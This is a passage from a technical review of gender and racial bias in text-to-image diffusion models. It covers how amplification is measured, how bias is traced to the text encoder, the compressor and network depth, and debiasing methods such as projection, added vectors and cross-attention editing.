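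Engineers fit the argument less well than the opening example suggests. In the paper's full results, women are 20.6% of the engineers in the random training sample and between 0% and 2.6% of those generated by version 1.4, depending on the prompt. Version 1.5 reached 10.6% with the face prompt but stayed below 2% with the other three. If 10% is the right figure for captions without gender, seven of the eight combinations of prompt and version still show 7 to 10 percentage points of amplification. Smith and colleagues give the 10% and 25% as their example of amplification, without mentioning the captions. They may be right that bias is amplified for engineers, but those two figures are not enough to show it.

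### What the remaining gap contains

The unexplained part depends heavily on the prompt. With both corrections applied to version 1.4, it was 1.11 points for the face prompt and 3.06 for the smiling prompt, neither clearly different from zero, but 4.05 for people at work and 8.72 for portraits. Doctors show how far the wording can move the result. Women were 40.8% of the doctors in the random training sample, and version 1.4 drew these shares:

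| Prompt | Women among generated doctors | *A* against the random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of the face of a doctor" | 33.7% | 7.1 |
| "A portrait photo of a doctor" | 3.8% | 37.0 |
| "A photo of a doctor smiling" | 14.6% | 26.2 |
| "A photo of a doctor at work" | 57.6% | changes direction |

The portrait prompt had the largest unexplained gap, even with captions chosen for their similarity to the prompt. LAION's formal portraits may show mostly men, but choosing captions this way should have accounted for much of that.

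The 4.35-point gap is an unreliable measure of the model bias. Stable Diffusion's later training used images with high aesthetic scores, while the comparison images came from the whole English part of LAION, so some of the gap may be dataset bias from the aesthetic filter. Seshadri and colleagues also generated every image at the default guidance scale of 7.5 with 50 steps, and those settings can shift the shares. They could not separate the text encoder's contribution because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data.

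The correction could also be too large. If the network learns about engineers in general from pictures captioned "female engineer", we should expect a share of women between 10% and 25%, and a result of 10% would include some amplification.

The measure *A* can also miss a reversal of the majority. If women go from 30% of the training images to 70% of the generated ones, *A* is zero. Seshadri and colleagues therefore left out occupations whose majority reversed. With the face prompt and version 1.4, this excluded 14 of the 62 occupations, including some with the largest changes in the study. Surgeons went from 30% women to 83%, and supervisors from 65% to 18%. The share of women changed by an average of 30 percentage points across the 14, compared with 12 across the other 48. Amplifying a majority cannot explain these reversals, and Seshadri and colleagues say that more research is needed.

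The labels also allow only two genders, and they come from CLIP, whose text encoder also guides Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, both from 2022, were trained mostly on short alt text, while Lens was trained on machine-written descriptions of about 109 words. A three-word prompt resembles those descriptions even less than it resembles alt text, which could widen the gap, but a rewriter that expands the prompt could narrow it again. The results for the 2022 versions may therefore not hold for a system like Lens.

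### Larger for some occupations, smaller for others

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, compared gender bias in LAION, CLIP and Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used CLIP, rather than a caption search, to find 1.83 million LAION images matching more than 150 occupations. A face-analysis program then labelled the gender of the people shown. They counted a skew as unchanged if the gender proportions in the generated images were within 4 percentage points of those in the LAION images.

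Stable Diffusion amplified the skew for 56% of the occupations, left it unchanged for 22% and reduced it for the other 22%. Teachers were close to evenly split in LAION but not in the generated images. For designers the generated images were more balanced than the data, and for aides the skew reversed. On average the generated images were more skewed, but Friedrich and colleagues saw no clear tendency for individual occupations.

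Friedrich and colleagues had not matched captions to prompts, so the mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues found may have inflated the 56%. The image search could have had the opposite effect. If CLIP associates firefighters with men, it will find male firefighters more easily, which would make LAION look more skewed than it is and hide some amplification. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge this problem and set a low threshold for a match so that the search would also find images of the less common gender. Searching captions instead misses pictures of firefighters whose captions don't include the word, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*.

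Friedrich and colleagues measured how close CLIP places pictures of men and women to pictures of different kinds of work. Pictures of men were closer to science and engineering, and pictures of women to the arts and caregiving, with effect sizes of about 0.6 standard deviations. The effects rose to about 1.5 when they compared white men with Black women. But they tested CLIP's image encoder, and Stable Diffusion uses its text encoder. OpenAI trained the two encoders to match images with their captions, so the text encoder probably has similar associations, but the test does not measure them or their effect on the generated pictures. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to attribute the change in skew to one component.

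### Why a gap from the workforce is different

Many audits compare generated images with labour statistics and call any exaggeration amplification. *How I Met Your Bias* objects that this comparison cannot show whether a model amplified the skew in its training data or merely copied it. For example, Luccioni and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion v1.4 made fairly balanced professions look mostly male, but the whole difference could already have been present in the LAION training data.

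A model can underrepresent women relative to the workforce even while reducing the skew in its training data. In Seshadri and colleagues' random sample, women were 13% of the managers. With the face prompt, women were 20.6% of the managers that version 1.4 generated, so *A* is −7.6. If women held 40% of real management jobs (an invented figure), an auditor could correctly report that the images showed 19 points too few women, but the network would not be to blame for that gap.

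The same applies to comparisons with whole populations. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compares neutral faces from eight models with estimates of the world's population and finds that all eight overrepresent young adults. This is good evidence that the models misrepresent the world, but it doesn't show that they add to the skew in their data. People may photograph and publish young faces more often, in which case a model that copied its data perfectly would have the same skew.

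### What a cleaner test needs

A better experiment needs training images that researchers can inspect and label, and test prompts worded like the captions. Even then, comparing one finished model with its data shows only the total change in bias. To find the cause, researchers need to retrain the model with one thing changed, and repeat each training run to see how much the result varies by chance.

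To remove the influence of text, Zhang and colleagues trained diffusion models from scratch without prompts, a text encoder or guidance. They used CelebA, which has more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 traits, and a set of fashion images. They generated 10,000 images at a time and labelled both generated and real images with the same classifier, so that its errors would partly cancel when the two were compared.

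For clear-cut traits in CelebA, including gender, eyeglasses and baldness, the shares shifted by an average of 0.71 points. For traits that come in degrees, such as smiling or looking young, the average was 3.25 points. Part of that larger shift comes from the classifier. Far more faces are borderline for smiling than for wearing glasses, so a slight change in expression changes the classifier's label for many of them.

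This is good evidence that learning from images need not by itself enlarge a skew much. The shifts may not always be small, though. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) found that deeper networks trained on CelebA generated the dataset's majority gender more often. Zhang and colleagues averaged the size of the shifts regardless of direction, so their 0.71 points could include reductions in skew as well as increases.

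In *Bias Begets Bias*, Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) trained a small model on 36,000 synthetic pictures of nurses, philosophers and people in general, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. The model received its prompts as uncorrected word representations learned from news text, in which "nurse" is closer to "woman" and "philosopher" is closer to "man". Women made up 59.6% of the generated nurses, 44.6% of the philosophers and 50.4% of the people in general.

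Both skews run in the direction expected if the text representation added them, but the samples were small. After discarding unclear images, Kuchlous and colleagues had 109 nurses and 130 philosophers. An unbiased model would produce a split at least as uneven as the nurses' about 5% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the philosophers' about 25% of the time. The 15-point difference between the two groups is stronger evidence, because chance would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time. The team did not train a second model with neutral word representations, which would have been the most direct comparison.

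A fuller design would vary both the images and the encoder. Here are invented results for four models, showing the share of women among generated doctors:

| Training images | Neutral text encoder | Skewed text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 30% women | 29% | 17% |
| 50% women | 50% | 43% |

With neutral text, the model nearly reproduces its data. The skewed encoder lowers the share of women by 12 points when the images are also skewed, but by only 7 when they are balanced. A claim that "the encoder causes 40% of the bias" would therefore depend on which images the developer had used. The table still shows how much each repair would achieve. Balancing the images raises the share of women from 17% to 43%, replacing the encoder raises it to 29%, and doing both raises it to 50%.

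*How I Met Your Bias* reports that one trained network can amplify or reduce its data's skew depending on the generation settings, so these settings have to stay the same across all four models. Such experiments are affordable for small models. Training a large commercial system four times would cost far more, so studies of large systems usually compare models that differ in many ways at once.

### When the training data are secret

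Without *T*, nobody can calculate *A*. Suppose 10% of the engineers a closed system depicts are women. The amplification is 15 points if women were 25% of the engineers in comparable training images, zero if they were 10%, and −5 points if they were 5%. An auditor can still compare the system's 10% with an equal split or with women's share of the engineering workforce, but should not call the difference amplification.

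Comparing products does not separate the effects of the data from those of the model. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) reports more balanced results for Meta's Emu than for Stable Diffusion, but OpenAI had not disclosed DALL·E's data and architecture, which made it hard to tell whether data or design caused the differences between models. A public dataset can substitute for an undisclosed one if there is good reason to think the two are similar. LAION-400M is a reasonable substitute for the LAION images used to train Stable Diffusion, but there is little reason to trust it as a substitute for a commercial collection that has gone through several more rounds of filtering and recaptioning.

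Auditors can learn more about the later stages, because they can change some of these and watch the output. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, split the total skew into two parts:

total skew = (share at the chosen guidance scale − share at a reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target share)

The first bracket can be calculated from generated images alone, so it works for a model whose training data are secret. Suppose 70% of the generated doctors are men with guidance switched off, and 85% are men at the default setting. If the target is 50%, the total skew is 35 percentage points, and turning guidance on accounts for 15 of them. Kim and colleagues call the other 20 points "model bias", but they include the effects of everything that happened before generation, from the choice of web pages to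 the last round of fine-tuning. An auditor who cannot see the training data cannot use this method to divide those 20 points further.

Outside auditors can do more of this when they have more access to the model. If the weights are downloadable, they can change the guidance scale, examine the text encoder separately, and compare versions saved before and after fine-tuning if the developer released both. If the product only accepts a prompt and returns a picture, they may not even be able to turn off prompt rewriting.

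Developers could close much of this gap without publishing any training images. For each common occupation, they could report how many training images show men and how many show women, with separate counts for captions that do and do not mention gender. OpenAI published something similar on a small scale when it reported how much its filters for DALL·E 2 had reduced the frequency of the words "woman" and "man". With these counts, an outsider could calculate *A* for a closed model and see whether its pictures of engineers are more skewed than the images it learned from.

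## Model bias: the text encoder, the image compressor and the network

An auditor who has a model's weights can test its text encoder without generating a picture or seeing any training data. The encoder turns each phrase into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the auditor can calculate whether the embedding of "a doctor" is closer to that of "a male doctor" or "a female doctor". To find out what bias the image compressor and the denoising network add, researchers have to run pictures through them, or train several versions and compare the results.

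### Where the encoder puts "doctor"

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the score that LAION's makers used to match images with captions. It is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Suppose "a doctor" scores 0.93 with "a male doctor" and 0.89 with "a female doctor" (invented figures). Dividing the first score by the second gives 1.04, and a ratio above 1 means a lean towards men.

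Kuchlous and colleagues used CLIP to calculate this ratio for 146 professions and found that it correlated only mildly with the share of men in Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures. One reason may be that the ratio also reflects how CLIP treats the words "man" and "woman" regardless of profession. An auditor can check this by calculating the same ratio for "a person".

The lean is easier to see in the word representations that they used for their own small model, the one trained on equal numbers of men and women:

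| Word | Similarity to "man" | Similarity to "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.255 | 0.441 |
| person | 0.534 | 0.547 |
| philosopher | 0.290 | 0.176 |

The model's pictures of nurses and philosophers leaned the same way as the words. Kuchlous and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the pictures can differ when two embeddings are close. Let *d* be the distance between the embeddings of "nurse" and "woman nurse", *T* the length of the denoising process, and *L* the largest change in the network's output per unit of change in the embedding. Then

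TVD ≤ √*T* · *L* · *d*

where TVD is the total variation distance between the pictures from the two prompts. If *d* is tiny, "nurse" has to give almost the same pictures as "woman nurse", so nearly all the nurses are women. As the team acknowledges, *d* has to be extremely small for this to apply. The result also gives no guarantee in the other direction. Even if "nurse" lies exactly halfway between men and women, the network may have learned from its pictures to draw women for that word.

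### From the encoder into the pictures

CLIP places text and images in the same space, so researchers can also measure how close a prompt is to images. For each of 80 occupations, the LightFair team generated images of men and of women in the job and averaged the embeddings of each set. They then measured how much closer the neutral prompt was to one average than to the other. "CEO" was closer to the images of men and "nurse" to the images of women. The team also generated 500 images for each occupation and found that occupations with a larger gap had a stronger gender skew in their images.

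For six occupations, they compared the gap before and after the denoising network had done its work. With *s* for cosine similarity, the gap in the text is

|*s*(doctor, male doctor) − *s*(doctor, female doctor)|

and the gap in the pictures is the same expression with average image embeddings in place of text embeddings. The gap in the pictures was larger. *LightFair* concludes that the encoder introduces bias and the denoising network amplifies it.

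The first part of that conclusion has better support than the second. Similarities between images and similarities between phrases may not be on the same scale. If CLIP places pictures of men and women further apart than the words "male" and "female", the gap measured on images will be larger than the gap measured on phrases, even if the network adds no bias. The network also learned from training pictures with their own skew, so it could draw mostly male CEOs even from a neutral embedding. Some of the increase may therefore be dataset bias.

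Changing the encoder while keeping the network fixed gives more convincing evidence about the encoder. In one such experiment, the skew in the pictures fell by more than half but did not disappear.

### Language models as text encoders

Many newer systems use a language model as the text encoder. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared four such systems, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, with four that use older encoders, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. They generated ten images for each of 1,024 prompts and scored the skew in gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, leaving out any attribute the prompt stated. The systems with language models followed prompts more closely but were more skewed, for both short prompts such as "a botanist" and long descriptions.

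The two groups also differ in training data, size and developer, so this comparison can't show that the encoder is responsible. In another test, Park and colleagues changed only the system prompt, a fixed instruction that systems of this kind add to the user's text to guide how the language model interprets it. When they removed it, the embeddings of neutral occupation prompts became less strongly associated with gender. Park and colleagues also had the language model turn its embeddings back into text. This text often contained gendered words that the user had not typed, but far fewer when the system prompt was removed.

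The demographic details in this recovered text matched the generated pictures 64% of the time, but that figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the text described a man 80% of the time and the picture independently showed a man 80% of the time, they would agree on gender in 68% of cases. The effect of removing the instruction is better evidence that the wording matters.

Deleting the instruction could make the system worse at following prompts, so Park and colleagues replace it. Their method, FairPro, has the language model list the stereotypes a prompt might trigger and then write a new instruction that preserves any attributes the prompt states. This reduced the skew at every level of prompt detail. Qwen-Image's score on a general test of prompt following fell only slightly, from 0.877 to 0.874, and the extra step added about 5% to the computation.

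### Does the image compressor lose some faces?

Smith and colleagues call the image compressor a "bias bottleneck". They argue that it keeps the features that dominate its training data and may discard specific skin tones, non-Western facial structures or cultural artefacts, which the second half of the compressor can't restore. This is plausible, since rare details contribute little to the average error a compressor is trained to minimise, but they don't measure the effect.

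Stable Diffusion's compressor had trouble with faces in general. According to *Where Flow Matching Leaks* (2026), the compressor's developers first trained it on OpenImages, a general photo collection. They later trained a version for another 280,000 steps on a mixture in which half the images came from a LAION collection of pictures of people. Faces improved, but an average improvement doesn't show whether all skin tones benefited equally.

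The closest measurement comes from compressors built for sending pictures over slow connections. In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) trained nine of these on faces 64 pixels wide and compared the restored pictures with the originals. Two standard measures of image error were nearly identical for African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but African faces came out visibly lighter at high compression. The accuracy of a classifier trained to recognise skin type, eye shape and other features fell most for the skin type of African faces and the eye shape of Asian faces.

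Some of that drop came from the classifier. When Qiu and colleagues merely blurred the original photographs, the classifier assigned a wrong, uncommon skin type to more than 30% of the African faces and at most 6% of the others. They therefore also asked people to judge the pictures. People's accuracy in identifying the original skin type of African faces fell by 32% at the strongest compression, so the lightening was real, though smaller than the classifier suggested.

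Balancing the training data by race did not reliably reduce the bias. One balanced dataset reduced it at moderate compression, but another left it unchanged or made it worse. Even a compressor trained only on African faces lightened some of them. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it shifted the darkest skin towards a slightly lighter skin type that was more common in the data. Results improved when they trained on the darkest type alone. A dataset can therefore have equal numbers of each race and still contain too few people with very dark skin.

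These compressors shrank images much more than those in image generators do. The strongest compression that people judged used about 0.02 bits per pixel, or around 80 bits for a whole face. Stable Diffusion v1 stores about 16,000 numbers for an image of 262,000 pixels. At 16 bits per number, that is 1 bit per pixel, fifty times as much. The comparison is rough, because Stable Diffusion doesn't pack its code as tightly, but it suggests that any lightening would be much weaker.

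A second study, *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026), found little sign of a special problem with learned compression. It tested face recognition on heavily compressed faces. A learned compressor had the most difficulty with the same skin tones as conventional image formats, and added no new bias. But some tones were represented by only four to seven people, and the test could miss skin that had become too light, because a program may still recognise the face.

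Neither study tested a compressor from a text-to-image system, so the claim about image generators remains untested. A researcher could test it easily, without generating any images, by passing photographs of people with many skin tones through the compressor of Stable Diffusion or FLUX.2, expanding them again, and measuring the change in colour and facial features.

### Network depth

Hakemi and colleagues tested whether the structure of the denoising network can itself increase a skew. They trained networks with two to six encoding blocks, each of which represents the image more abstractly than the one before. The networks used no prompts or text encoder. The first training sets contained only handwritten sixes and nines, in proportions from 60–40 to 90–10. The smallest network nearly matched the proportions in its training data, while deeper ones generated the more common digit more often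 than it appeared in the data.

They then repeated the test with CelebA, the set of celebrity photographs, in which 58.32% of the people are women. They generated 10,000 images from each network:

| Encoding blocks | Women in generated images | Points above the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.67% | 1.4 |
| 2, enlarged | 59.15% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 60.82% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 62.78% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 69.64% | 11.3 |
| 6 | 71.15% | 12.8 |

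The enlarged two-block network, included as a control, has almost as many adjustable weights as the six-block network but showed almost no amplification, so the number of weights can't explain the result. With 10,000 images, random sampling shifts each measurement by only about 1 point either way. Different training runs of the same network might vary more than that, but a steady rise across five depths is unlikely to be due to chance.

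Hakemi and colleagues explain the effect by comparing the trained network to a landscape in which training images are valleys. Generation starts high up, from random noise, and runs downhill into a valley. More abstract representations smooth the landscape, so neighbouring valleys merge. A merged valley usually produces the most common type of image among those it absorbed.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly this could increase a skew. Suppose valleys merge at random in groups of three and each merged valley takes on the majority type. If the majority's share is *p*, its share after merging is

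3*p*² − 2*p*³

A 60% share grows to 65% after one round of merging, 72% after two and 80% after three. An even split stays even. Merging has this effect only if the two types of valley are mixed together. If pictures of men mostly lie next to other pictures of men, merging neighbours barely changes the shares. Hakemi and colleagues measured the shares in the images but did not observe valleys merging, so this explanation is less certain than the effect of depth.

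It is also unclear whether the effect carries over to large text-to-image systems. Their networks learn from captions, which contain much more information about each picture, and generate images for a particular prompt. Many current systems also use transformers, which keep the same number of image patches from one layer to the next, so adding layers doesn't make the image coarser in the same way. Hakemi and colleagues bypassed the most abstract block of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The pictures for "an actress", "a queen" and "a woman" then became almost the same, but the team did not count how many images showed each gender.

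Smith and colleagues go beyond what this experiment shows when they cite it for the claim that the main network of a text-to-image system often exaggerates the skew in its data. Zhang and colleagues' prompt-free models of the same faces showed only small average shifts in clear-cut traits. Depth can cause amplification in small networks, but this doesn't show that a particular commercial model has the same problem.

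### Removing the gender direction

If an encoder places "doctor" too close to men, one remedy is to remove the part of the embedding that carries gender. Let *z* be the embedding and *g* an arrow of length 1 that points from "female" towards "male". The corrected embedding is

*z*′ = *z* − (*z* · *g*) *g*

The product *z* · *g* measures how far the embedding *z* points in the gender direction *g*. Projection subtracts that amount along *g*, so the embedding no longer points toward either gender.

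Finding the right direction is harder than removing it. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, derived the direction from the embeddings of prompts such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". In one test, they used CLIP to classify hair colour and measured the gap between its average accuracy and its lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and hair colour. Removing the direction by plain projection widened the gap from 14.9 to 15.9 points in the version of CLIP that Stable Diffusion v1 uses.

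They then added pairs of prompts that should mean the same once gender is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". The new projection *P* stays close to the plain one, *P*₀, while bringing the members of each pair together:

minimise ‖*P* − *P*₀‖² + (*λ*/*n*) · Σ ‖*P* *z*ᵢ − *P* *z*ⱼ‖²

Here *n* is the number of pairs, *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ are the two embeddings in a pair, and *λ* sets how much weight the pairs get. This calibration shrank the gap to 10.1 points. The formula can be solved directly, so the method needs no training.

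A debiasing method for image generators has to weaken the model's default gender associations without preventing users from specifying a gender. If a correction made "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" identical, users could no longer ask for either. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) reports balanced gender for neutral prompts in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and fewer wrong images than earlier methods when the prompt states a gender.

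Bias can also survive the projection. Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, adapted Chuang and colleagues' method to FLUX.1-dev and generated 100 images for each of four occupations that the method had not been fitted to. They measured gender diversity by entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* · log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of each gender. The score is 0 if all the images show the same gender and 1 for an even split, and a single man among 99 women gives 0.08.

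| FLUX.1-dev | Fire fighter | Mechanic | Flight attendant | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Projection | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Added gender vector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Added gender-and-race vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.68 |

The projection made mechanics much more diverse, but every nurse still had the same gender. One possible reason is that FLUX.1-dev has a second text encoder, T5, which still passes on the word "nurse" as before. Another is that the denoising network learned to generate women for "nurse" without relying on a gender direction.

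The embedding may also retain traces of gender. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined word embeddings after two such corrections and could still recover the gender associations from the distances between supposedly neutral words. For example, "nurse" might no longer point towards "woman" but still be close to "receptionist" and other words with the same stereotype. They studied only language, but an image generator also receives the whole embedding, and its network could respond to any remaining pattern.

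### Adding a direction

Sambandham and Schön push the embedding towards a chosen group instead of trying to make it neutral. They took ten professions, compared CLIP's embedding of each with and without the word "female", and averaged the differences. The result, scaled to length 1, is a vector *v* that represents "female" in general. They made similar vectors for "male", for four racial groups and for combinations of the two attributes. To generate a picture, they add one to the prompt's embedding *e*:

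*e*′ = *e* + *α* · *v*

The number *α* sets the strength. The program draws a vector at random for each image, so an operator who wants equal shares can have it add "male" half the time and "female" the other half. With a projection, the random starting noise still determines each person's gender, so the shares may take any value.

On FLUX.1-dev, this brought all four occupations close to an even gender split, as the table shows. The gender vector did little to increase racial diversity, and the score for fire fighters fell from 0.17 to 0.08. The combined vectors raised that score to 0.82 but left nurses less balanced by gender than the gender vector alone did. According to three models that answered questions about the images, they mostly still looked like the right occupation. For mechanics, the models' average confidence in the occupation fell from 0.64 to 0.61 with the gender vector,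 compared with 0.52 after the projection.

The right strength depends on the word. In a separate test, the carpenter changed from a man to a woman at a strength of about 0.75, but the nurse didn't change from a woman to a man until about 1.5. Above 3, the pictures stopped looking like the occupation. Sambandham and Schön used 1.25 throughout the main comparison, which was not always enough. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the gender vector raised the score for flight attendants from 0.00 to only 0.39, meaning that about 8 in 100 pictures showed the less common gender.

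The method also applies one vector to the whole picture, so it can't reliably give two people in the same scene different genders. A prompt for "a team of doctors" could produce all men or all women, which looks balanced only over many images. Adding a "female" vector does much the same as adding the word "female" to the prompt, so the comparison should have included that simpler method, but it didn't.

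Other researchers train the added vector, or a small module that produces it, instead of calculating it from word pairs. Smith and colleagues group these methods because they all add a corrective signal to the embedding and leave the image network unchanged.

### Fine-tuning the encoder

*LightFair* changes the encoder permanently. It generates pictures of men and women in an occupation, averages the embeddings for each gender, and adjusts a small set of extra weights until the gender-neutral prompt is equally far from both averages. Further terms in the objective keep the male and female prompts equally well matched to their pictures and stop the neutral prompt from drifting away from the occupation. Training doesn't require running the whole image generator at every step, as it does in methods that fine-tune a model towards a target mix in its own output.

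The team proves that, under certain assumptions, equal distances lead to equal shares, but in practice equal distances only bring the shares closer. On a score where 0 means equal shares, gender skew in Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.30 and racial skew from 0.54 to 0.18. Equalising the distances without the other terms helped only a little, which the team attributes to overfitting.

Those figures come from prompts with fixed wording. For 30 occupation prompts taken from LAION captions, the gender score fell from 0.61 to 0.48, with a large spread between prompts. Pictures of two people improved more, from 0.35 to 0.13.

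Changing the encoder can also damage the picture. In LightFair's experiments, using the corrected encoder from the first denoising step sometimes produced unwanted objects. The overall scene forms early and the details that indicate gender form later, so LightFair uses the original encoder for the first quarter of the process and the corrected one for the rest. Switching much later has little effect, because the person's appearance has already taken shape.

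### Editing the layers that read the prompt

The denoising network reads the embedding through its cross-attention layers. In each of these layers, one table of weights (a matrix) helps to decide which words matter for a region, and a second determines what those words contribute. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, rewrite these matrices directly. If *c* is the embedding of "doctor", *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the embeddings of "male" and "female", and *W*₀ is an original matrix, they want the new matrix to respond to "doctor" with

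*v** = *W*₀ (*c* + *α*₁*a*₁ + *α*₂*a*₂)

The numbers *α*₁ and *α*₂ set how strongly the word should pull towards each gender. The difficulty is that the matrix also handles every other word. Suppose a developer edits "doctor" alone, with only a general penalty *λ* on changes to the matrix, as an earlier method did. The response to "teacher", whose embedding is *c*′, then changes too:

change for "teacher" = change for "doctor" × (*c* · *c*′) / (‖*c*‖² + *λ*)

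If the embeddings of "doctor" and "teacher" have equal length and a similarity of 0.8, and the penalty is small, "teacher" receives 80% of the change meant for "doctor". A correction that produces more female doctors could therefore increase the skew in a set of teachers that already leans female.

Gandikota and colleagues limit this by listing the words that should stay as they are. Their new matrix *W* minimises

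Σ ‖*W* *c*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ*‖² + Σ ‖*W* *c*ⱼ − *W*₀ *c*ⱼ‖²

The first sum covers the words to change and the second the words to preserve. A single calculation finds the best *W* in less than a minute. Because no formula gives the right values of *α*, the program generates pictures, measures the shares, adjusts the edit and repeats. Once a profession is within 5 points of its target, the program adds it to the list of words to preserve, so later edits don't undo the correction. The program edited 35 professions in one model this way.

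Someone still has to compile the list of what to protect. *MIST* (2024) points out that protecting other jobs while correcting "firefighter" took a catalogue of 225 professions, which is hard to compile by hand. It proposes making the edit only through the marker that ends the prompt, which should interfere less with other words. Making too many edits also degrades the model's images. When Gandikota and colleagues used their method to erase artists' styles, image quality held up for 100 artists but had collapsed by 500. The limit may be higher or lower for correcting professions.

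The LightFair team compared the main types of correction on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Lower skew scores are better, and a higher prompt match is better:

| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Gender skew | Racial skew | Prompt match after gender correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.85 | 0.63 | 29.90 |
| Projection | 0.43 | 0.49 | 28.20 |
| Cross-attention edit | 0.90 | 0.50 | 29.41 |
| LightFair encoder | 0.33 | 0.40 | 30.82 |

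The projection halved the gender skew but made the images match the prompt somewhat less well. The cross-attention edit reduced racial skew but left gender skew no better. Gandikota and colleagues, however, report fairer gender ratios, and their procedure is supposed to continue until the shares are close to the target. Perhaps the edit worked for their prompts but not for the wording in this test, "Photo portrait of a CEO, a person". The LightFair team may also have run it with less suitable settings, as can easily happen when researchers test a rival method.

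LightFair's advantage in prompt match also needs some caution, because CLIP computes that score and LightFair tunes the encoder by moving its output closer to images in CLIP's space. A developer choosing between these corrections would learn more from testing each on the same new prompts, with a different model or human judges scoring the match, and from checking professions that nobody had tried to correct.

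## Bias added by the training objective, fine-tuning and preference scores

The training procedure can skew a generator even if the developer has balanced the training images and corrected the text encoder. The main training run minimises an average error, a later round often uses images chosen for their visual appeal, and many developers then tune the generator towards images that a reward model scores highly. The evidence that these steps change who appears in the generated images is strongest for reward models and weakest for the average error.

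### What averaging does to rare cases

The training error is an average over all examples, so a group's influence on it depends on the group's share of the dataset. Suppose a dataset has 990 pictures of male firefighters and 10 of female ones, and the network starts with equal errors on both. Reducing the error on the men by 1% lowers the average as much as reducing the error on the women by 99%. When the network has limited capacity or training time, improving its pictures of men therefore lowers the average most. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) gives a general theory of this effect for gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights. The model first fits the majority and only later starts to learn the minority's features.

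If women make up 1% of a generator's training data, averaging alone doesn't make it generate fewer than that. A network with perfect estimates would match the data, so a shortfall can only come from errors in a real network's estimates.

Zhang and colleagues found an average shift of 0.71 points for clear-cut traits. That is small for gender, but if only 2% of faces have a trait, a loss of that size would remove more than a third of those faces. Limited capacity seems to matter, because a narrower version of the network had larger shifts. Hakemi and colleagues found more skew in deeper networks, but they varied depth instead of width. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the saved version with the best image quality did not necessarily have the smallest shifts, so a developer needs to measure both.

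A model can also generate groups in the wrong proportions when none of them is rare in the training data. Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, studied models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with equal numbers of ten classes such as horses and trucks. NVIDIA's EDM model generated some classes too often and others too rarely. Using a coarse sampler, the program that removes the noise, roughly doubled the imbalance of the same network, so part of the imbalance came from the sampler. Repeating a test with a finer sampler can therefore help show whether a skew comes from training.

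For very rare groups, theory predicts a further disadvantage. Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, calculated when a simplified model can first distinguish a group during generation. This happens once

*b* · *s*² ≈ constant

where *b* is the group's share of the data and *s* is the strength of the image signal that remains under the noise. A group with 1% of the data needs a signal about ten times as strong as a group with nearly all of it, so it emerges much later in the process. With a 70–30 split, both groups emerge at almost the same time. The order in which the model learned the groups during training depended more on variety than on numbers, and groups with more varied pictures usually came first. These results concern timing and do not predict how often each group appears in the finished images.

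In most experiments, models generate worse pictures of rare classes than of common ones. *CORAL* (Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues, 2025) used a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 times as many airplanes as trucks. The network's representations of rare classes overlapped with those of common ones, and its pictures of rare classes varied less and included features of the common ones. In *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025), a standard diffusion model mostly produced near-copies of the training images for rare classes. Both experiments requested each class by name, so they correspond to prompts like "a female firefighter" rather than "a firefighter".

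*Imbalance in Balance* (2025) tested whether models struggle with a rare object because they have too few examples of it or because those examples are too small a share of the training data. The researchers fine-tuned a text-to-image model on pictures of two objects, then asked for both in one image. With 15,000 pictures of one object and 150 of the other, 20% of the images for "piano" and "submarine" were correct. When they cut the common object to 150 pictures as well, 56% were correct, although the model had no additional examples of the rare one. Each percentage comes from only 25 captions, so the change is from 5 successes to 14. The same cut improved results for a pair made of twins and volcanoes from 20% to 64%.

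Their remedy gives more weight to images that the network predicts badly without a caption:

*D* · ‖*ε* − *ε̂*(*z*ₜ, *t*, *c*)‖², with *D* = ‖*ε* − *ε̂*(*z*ₜ, *t*, ∅)‖^*γ*

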